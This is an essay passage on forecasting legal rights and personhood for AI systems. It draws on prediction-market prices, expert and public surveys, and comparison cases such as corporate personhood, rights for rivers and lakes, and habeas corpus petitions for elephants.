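By May 2026, Manifold's expected date for the court ruling had moved forward to 2050, while its prices for federal property rights and protection from cruelty had not changed. Manifold traders also gave the site's own version of the 2035 question a 36% probability, more than twice the Metaculus figure from seven months earlier.

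The prices of the two property markets are inconsistent. Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* counts only federal law. Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* counts any state or federal law, ruling or regulation, however restricted the right, and allows ten more years. Almost anything that resolved the first as yes would also resolve the second as yes, so the second should have the higher price, but it was eight points lower.

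In a busy market, someone would have corrected this mismatch for profit. A trader could buy "no" on the federal market for Ṁ0.62 and "yes" on the broader one for Ṁ0.30, paying Ṁ0.92. The "yes" share would pay Ṁ1 if federal law recognised AI property rights in time, and the "no" share would pay Ṁ1 if it didn't. The trader would gain at least Ṁ0.08, or nearly 9%, but might have to wait until 2040, which works out at about 0.6% a year. That return would attract few traders, particularly in play money.

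Pricing errors therefore persist when deadlines are distant, and they arise easily in small markets. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000, more than twice the total bet on federal property rights by December 2025, so one enthusiast with a new account could have moved that market's price a long way.

Manifold states on its market *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally* that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. This is impressive, but the figure can only come from markets that have already closed, and no Manifold market has yet run for 25 years. Good calibration on next month's elections is therefore little evidence of accuracy on property law in 2050.

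The criteria differ enough that the same event could count as a success under one set and a failure under another. In the court market, a ruling counts even if a higher court later overturns it, so an American judgment as short-lived as Justice Beach's would be enough. If a court recognised only partial status, the market's creators would ask whether the AI had most of the rights of other legal persons. An AI system whose only legal power was to hold a bank account would probably not count there, but could easily count in the broader property market. One user of that market asked about a company that agrees to do whatever an AI says, which is Bayern's scheme. The market's criteria seem to exclude it, because they don't treat organisations that use AI as AI entities.

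Other prices from May 2026 are hard to reconcile too. Traders gave a 35% chance that some government would recognise an AI as a "person" deserving some rights before 2029, but only a 58% chance that any country would recognise AI or robots as non-human persons with legal rights by the end of 2055. If the first price were right and the yearly probability stayed the same, the chance by 2055 would be about 99%. Traders in the first market were most likely allowing for another announcement like the one about Sophia, since 35% would be extraordinarily high for an enforceable right within three years.

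### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. In this survey, a digital mind is a computer system that can have experiences. The median forecast was a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050.

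Caviola and Saad then told participants to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked about the world ten years after its creation. The median answers were:

- an 88% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to have good or bad experiences, 80% that as many would claim legal protection from harm, and 70% that as many would claim civil rights such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote;
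- 50% of citizens in favour of basic protection from harm, and 30% in favour of civil rights as well;
- a 37.5% chance that rights for digital minds would be among the five most contentious issues in US politics.

These forecasts cover what machines will say and what the public will think. They don't predict whether laws will follow, and some participants cited the treatment of animals as a reason to doubt it, since many people condemn factory farms but still buy the meat. Only one participant in ten expected a majority of citizens to favour civil rights for machines.

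All these answers are also conditional. Multiplying 37.5% by the 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040 gives a rough unconditional figure of 15% for the political forecast. This leaves out digital minds created later and systems that people merely believe to be conscious, which could cause an equally bitter argument. The forecast about 10,000 claimants is less informative than it looks, because 10,000 could be a tiny share of all digital minds. If Suleyman is right that training largely determines the statements models produce about themselves, the number of claimants will depend on a few companies' decisions.

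Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, avoided much of this problem by surveying 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences, along with 825 US adults. In May 2024 the two groups gave similar median estimates of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, at 25% for the researchers and 30% for the public.

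### What the public favours

Most surveys of the public measure preferences, usually on the assumption that the AI can feel. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) surveyed 1,061 US adults about legal personhood, standing and general protection for sentient AI and eight other groups. The Sentience Institute has asked US adults about legal rights in its AIMS survey since 2021, and *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from the 2024 round. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* covers a much narrower group of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support.

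| Survey | What people favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez and Winter | Personhood for sentient AI in at least some cases | About a third |
| AIMS, 2021 and 2023 | Legal rights for sentient AI | 37%, then 38% |
| AIMS, 2024 | A ban on developing sentient AI | 66% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Computing rights, such as access to energy, for AI with subjective experience | 49% of the public, 35% of AI researchers |
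| Verasight, September 2025 | Limited rights for very advanced AI | 38%, against 34% for no rights and 8% for human-like rights |

Forecasters greatly underestimated support for legal rights for sentient AI in Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed with* (2022). The median prediction among 30 people was 15%, and their combined forecast gave a 75% chance that the share would be below about 25%. The actual share was 37%. This is one of the few forecasts about machine rights with an exact and undisputed result.

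Public support for AI legal rights in the AIMS survey does not justify raising forecasts of legal change to match. The survey found that 37% of Americans support legal rights for AI that can feel, but in the 2024 round only 17% of respondents believed that any such AI existed. The AIMS percentages also include people who only "somewhat agree" and leave out those with no opinion. The survey is compatible with the almost unanimous vote in Tennessee's House to exclude AI from the definition of a person, because few of the 37% may object to denying personhood to today's chatbots.

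A ban on developing sentient AI is more popular than giving it rights, and support for a ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Someone could consistently favour both if they think sentient machines would deserve rights but humans would be unlikely to respect them.

People are also more willing to give machines duties than freedoms. Dreksler and colleagues found that strong majorities favored holding an AI with subjective experience accountable for its actions, while civil and political rights, computing rights and autonomy had the least support. The European Parliament's electronic person likewise had a duty but no listed rights. Dreksler and colleagues also found that support for protecting AI with subjective experience was close to support for protecting businesses and far below support for protecting animals. Martínez and Winter similarly found that people wanted less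 legal protection for sentient AI than for any other group except corporations.

Survey results depend a good deal on how respondents are recruited. In 2024 the Sentience Institute put the same questions to 1,099 people from its usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific group knew more about AI and showed less moral concern for it, and 57% of them supported the ban, compared with 66% of the usual sample. That nine-point gap is larger than the whole rise in support since 2021, so an apparent shift in opinion between two surveys may only reflect how respondents were recruited.

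## Rivers, animals and companies as comparison cases

No court or legislature has made a machine a legal person, so a forecaster who looks only at machines will find no successes. Companies, rivers and animals give a better base rate because people proposed legal status for them too, and some of those proposals succeeded. Forecasters can also use these cases to test the theories behind the machine forecasts, several of which assumed that machines would gain rights as other groups had.

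### Companies

Nobody made companies legal persons for the companies' own sake. Before 1844, founders in Britain who wanted a company that could own property and sue in its own name needed a royal charter or a special act of Parliament. From 1844 they could register one instead, and from 1855 investors could limit their losses to the money they had put in.

Suppose 50 people each put £100 into a cotton mill. Without a company, a supplier with an unpaid bill might have to sue all 50, and any of them could lose their house. If they form a company, the supplier sues the company instead, and no investor loses more than £100. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains corporate personhood in much the same way, using a theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg. Investors can pool their money and limit their risk, the economy grows, and people whom the company harms have somebody to sue. Suppliers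 and victims lose money when the company can't pay.

The backlash against treating companies as persons came late and has achieved little. Liebman mentions resolutions by US states and towns calling for a constitutional amendment to end corporate personhood. By then every state recognised companies as persons, and much of the economy depended on that status.

### Ecuador and the Whanganui River

Stone proposed rights for nature in 1972, and about 30 years passed before any government adopted the idea. Liebman gives three early examples. In 2002 the Navajo Nation recognised that all creation, including plants and animals, has "rights and freedoms to exist". In 2006 Tamaqua, a small town in Pennsylvania, declared ecosystems to be persons. In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to put rights for nature in its constitution. The constitution gives Pachamama, often translated as Mother Earth,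 a right to respect for its existence and life cycles. Indigenous activists influenced this provision and similar laws elsewhere. Such laws would mainly burden companies and public bodies whose projects damage ecosystems.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gives the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Two people act for the river, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in it and the other by the government.

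New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person to settle a dispute between humans. The explanatory note to the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* describes how the Crown had gained control of the river, removed minerals and traditional structures from it, and diverted its headwaters for hydroelectric power. According to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, the state paid $80 million in redress, $1 million to set up the legal framework and $30 million into a fund for the river's health.

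Private owners lost almost nothing. The act transferred only the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river, left existing property rights and permits unchanged, and gave the river no ownership of its water. A farmer may still need a permit to draw water, but doesn't need the consent of the river's two representatives. Reynecke calls the law "an instrumentally hollow framework" and argues that it sidestepped the Māori claim to power and property. If so, that is probably one reason Parliament was willing to pass it.

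### The Ganges, for 109 days

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons. A resident, Mohd. Salim, had brought the case. More than 500 million people depend on the two rivers for water, and untreated sewage and industrial waste enter them every day. According to Natural Justice's *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand and Others* (2020), the judges granted the rivers personhood because officials had not obeyed the court's orders of December 2016 on mining and encroachment near the Ganges. The judges relied partly on Indian precedents that treat a Hindu idol as a legal person.

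The court appointed three officials to protect the rivers, including Uttarakhand's chief secretary and its advocate general. Uttarakhand then appealed to the Supreme Court to take away the rivers' legal status, even though its own officials were supposed to speak for them. According to SCC Online, the state argued that the central government should decide how to protect the rivers because they run through several states.

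The Supreme Court of India suspended the ruling on 7 July 2017. Its one-sentence order, *State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017), gives no reasons. A news report, *Rivers do not have same rights as humans* (2017), nevertheless reported that the court had ruled that the rivers cannot be considered "living entities". Anyone scoring a forecast about the Ganges should record a grant of personhood that lasted 109 days before the court suspended it, not a decision that rivers can't be persons.

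### Lake Erie and the waters of Florida

In August 2014, toxins from algae left nearly half a million people around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for three days. Kilbert (2020) explains in *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* that the algae feed on phosphorus, most of which comes from farm runoff. Federal law barely regulates this runoff, and Ohio relies mainly on voluntary measures. Residents collected over 10,000 signatures for an amendment to the city's charter that gave Lake Erie the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". The amendment won 61% of the vote in February 2019, despite an opposing campaign funded largely by the oil company BP. Only 16,215 people voted, so the amendment received slightly fewer votes than the petition had signatures.

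The amendment came close to meeting Stone's three conditions. Any resident could sue in the lake's name, and the damages would be the cost of restoring the lake. But the money would go to the city, so the lake would benefit only if the city spent it on restoration.

A farm sued the day after Toledo's vote, and the state of Ohio joined the case. In *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2020), Judge Jack Zouhary found the new rights so vague that catching a fish or pulling up weeds might violate them. He also held that a city cannot override state law to protect a lake that borders four states and two countries. He left open whether a lake could ever have rights. He thought Toledo could probably pass a valid law against water pollution, and pointed to Madison, Wisconsin, which had restricted phosphorus fertilisers. Toledo appealed,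 then dropped the appeal in May 2020 to save money.

In July 2019, less than five months after the vote and before the judge ruled, Ohio's legislators added a clause to a 2,600-page budget bill that bars nature and ecosystems from suing in state courts. Kilbert thought the amendment was legally flawed but still considered the clause an overreaction.

In 2020, while a similar campaign was still under way in Orange County, both houses of Florida's legislature voted unanimously to ban local laws that give nature rights. The county's voters approved their charter amendment that year anyway. Two lakes, two streams and a marsh then sued to stop a housing development, but a judge dismissed the case because of the state law (Central Florida Public Media's *Judge strikes down "rights of nature" charter amendment* (2022)). The waters lost their appeal in January 2024. That December, another appeal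 court struck down a similar measure in Titusville at the city's request, according to Space Coast Daily's *Florida 5th District Court of Appeal Rejects Titusville's 'Right to Clean Water'* (2024).

### Happy the elephant

By the early 1980s, American animal lawyers were arguing that animals should be legal persons. US courts have rejected the argument every time. The best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked for a writ of habeas corpus, which frees people from unlawful detention, to have Happy moved to a sanctuary.

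In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused by five votes to two to grant an elephant a writ of habeas corpus. It was essentially undisputed that elephants are self-aware, solve problems and feel empathy. The majority held that such abilities are "not a determinative factor", since the writ protects humans because they are human. It added that animals cannot take on legal duties, and that companies were not a precedent because they are "legal constructs through which human beings act".

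The judges also worried about the consequences. They listed who would have to defend such cases, including farmers, pet owners, researchers and zoos, and expected "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". Colorado's highest court turned down a similar petition for elephants in 2025.

A few courts in other countries have been more willing to recognise animals' rights. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who then moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. Another Argentine court has since declared a cougar a "subject of rights". In a 2022 case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, Ecuador's Constitutional Court recognised rights for individual animals under the constitution's rights of nature.

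### The base rate

The table counts from 1972 for nature, when Stone published his article, and from about 1983 for animals.

| Case | Time to first grant | Who pushed | Who would pay | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | No clear first proposal; the status developed over centuries | Founders and investors | Suppliers and victims of companies that cannot pay | Calls to end corporate personhood, so far without success |
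| Nature, Ecuador | 36 years (2008) | Indigenous activists, among others | Companies and public bodies that damage ecosystems | No repeal |
| Nature, Whanganui River | 45 years (2017) | Whanganui iwi | The state | No repeal; the act was still in force in 2026 |
| Nature, Ganges | 45 years (2017) | A resident and two judges | Governments that would have to clean up the river | Suspended after 109 days |
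| Nature, US towns | 34 years (2006) | Residents and campaign groups | Farms, developers and other businesses | Court defeats; bans in Ohio, Florida, Idaho and Utah |
| Animals, United States | No grant in 43 years | Animal lawyers | Zoos, farmers, pet owners and researchers | Bans in Idaho and Utah |
| Animals, elsewhere | 33 years (2016) | Animal advocates | Zoos and owners | No general ban comparable to Idaho's |
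| Machines | No grant in 38 years, counting from McNally and Inayatullah | Philosophers, futurists and lawyers | Developers and owners, or victims if the machine cannot pay | Laws in four US states |

Nature and animals both took a little over 30 years to win their first grant of legal rights anywhere. Both times fall within the range of 25 to 50 years that McNally and Inayatullah gave for robots in 1988, before either outcome was known. But two cases are very few, and the starting dates are debatable because many Indigenous peoples had treated rivers and animals as something like persons or relatives long before Stone or the animal lawyers wrote.

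The chance of a grant somewhere is also very different from the chance in one particular country. Liebman reports that six countries have adopted some form of rights for nature. With about 195 countries and 54 years since Stone's article, this comes to

6 / (195 × 54) ≈ 0.06%

per country per year, or about 0.6% per decade. Six grants in 54 years also mean about 1.1 per decade worldwide. If grants arrived independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in a given decade would be 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%. A forecaster who applied nature's record to machines should therefore be about a hundred times more confident about "any country" than about, say, Canada.

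The steady rate is a simplification, because no country gave nature rights until Ecuador did in 2008, 36 years after Stone's article. The 38 years without a grant of rights to machines are evidence against one coming soon, but as Ecuador's case shows, they don't mean that one will never come.

The reversals are less encouraging for supporters of machine rights. Judges ruled against the measures in Toledo, Orange County and Titusville, and in 2015 a federal judge struck down part of a similar ordinance in Grant Township, Pennsylvania. Questions about machine rights should therefore specify how long a grant has to last. The Ganges ruling would count as a success if the status only had to be granted, but not if it had to last a year.

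### Four explanations of the forecasts' errors

Kurzweil, Winfield and Rademeyer all made legal status depend mainly on what machines could do or convince people of. The comparison cases give this theory very little support. Happy's lawyers proved nearly everything they wanted to about elephants' minds and still lost, while a river, which has no mind, became a legal person by statute. Companies are legal persons too, though they have no abilities apart from those of the people who run them. Ability may have helped Cecilia, since lawyers tend to bring these cases for animals known for their intelligence, such as apes and elephants, but it has persuaded only a few judges even in animal cases.

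The idea that rights expand step by step, which many writers took from Stone's remark about the "unthinkable", does better in one respect, because a legal status can spread quickly between similar things. New Zealand made Te Urewera, a mountainous region, a legal person in 2014, three years before the Whanganui River. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) points out that the Indian judges ruled five days after New Zealand's parliament passed the river bill. The judges seem to have borrowed from the bill, since it and the ruling both call for a "human face" to act for the river and describe it as running from the mountains to the sea.

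But legal personhood has not spread nearly as easily from one kind of thing to another. Lawyers for Happy the elephant cited companies, and the judges dismissed the comparison. Campaigns for rivers and animals may even have set back personhood for machines, because legislators in Idaho and Utah responded by banning it for nature, animals and AI together. A forecaster who saw rivers gaining rights in 2017 and raised the probability of machine personhood everywhere would have been wrong about those two states.

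A third theory, behind the European Parliament's idea of an electronic person, was that a gap in liability would force the law to create a new kind of person. Companies fit this theory best because they give victims somebody to sue, but people mainly wanted them to raise money and limit their own losses. The Whanganui River did not become a person to fill a gap in liability either, and the Crown kept some liabilities for the riverbed it gave away.

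Toledo is a clearer test because the rules on farm runoff had a real gap, which led to a proposal for a new kind of legal person. The judge rejected the proposal and recommended an ordinary rule about fertiliser, much as the EU later chose to hold existing people and companies liable for AI. Gaps in liability therefore seem to be a good predictor of proposals for new legal persons, but a poor predictor of whether they are adopted.

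McNally and Inayatullah expected robots to gain rights in a crisis, and many people believe that institutions act only after harm. Grants of rights to nature mostly fit this pattern. The Whanganui settlement followed more than a century of grievances, the Ganges ruling followed years of pollution, and Toledo's vote followed a water crisis. But harm was not enough by itself, since Lake Erie lost its rights even though its algae kept returning.

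The bans do not fit this theory. Ohio's legislators acted before any farmer had been fined for violating the lake's new rights, and Florida's acted before Orange County had voted. Idaho's ban was also a precaution. Farmers and developers could see what they might lose without waiting for it to happen. Of the four theories, this one has the most support for grants of rights, but a forecaster using it would have expected the bans on AI personhood to come much later than they did.

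The cases fit a simpler explanation better than any of the four. A nonhuman thing tends to gain lasting status when that status solves a problem for an organised group of people and no other influential group loses much by it. Investors wanted companies, and the iwi wanted recognition of their river, which came at the state's expense. Toledo's residents were organised too, but their demand threatened farms across the watershed. This explanation is based on the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on others before anyone relies on it heavily.

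### Copies, owners and speech

Cases about rivers and elephants could be a poor guide to machines because, as Brakel pointed out, anyone can copy an AI system. There is only one Whanganui River, so Parliament knew it was creating one person. The New York judges feared an "inevitable flood" of petitions when the Bronx Zoo had two elephants left, and software would give them much better grounds for that fear.

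Machines also have owners, who could oppose or support personhood. If personhood meant that a developer could no longer sell or delete its models, the developer would oppose it at least as strongly as farmers opposed rights for Lake Erie. But the developer might lobby for personhood if it allowed liability to be shifted onto a program with no money. Machines would then be like companies, whose owners wanted the status, and could gain it much faster than rivers did. No river or elephant has had an owner with this incentive, so we cannot tell from the animal and nature cases how legislators would respond to it.

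An AI system could also say what it wants, instruct a lawyer and perhaps keep a contract. The Ganges depended on officials whose own government opposed its legal status, and Happy's lawyers and keepers disagreed about whether the elephant would be better off in a sanctuary. A machine that could keep a contract would partly answer the objection that animals cannot take on duties, so capability might matter more for machines than it has for animals. But a judge would have to allow for the effect of training on what the machine says, a problem that does not arise with an elephant.
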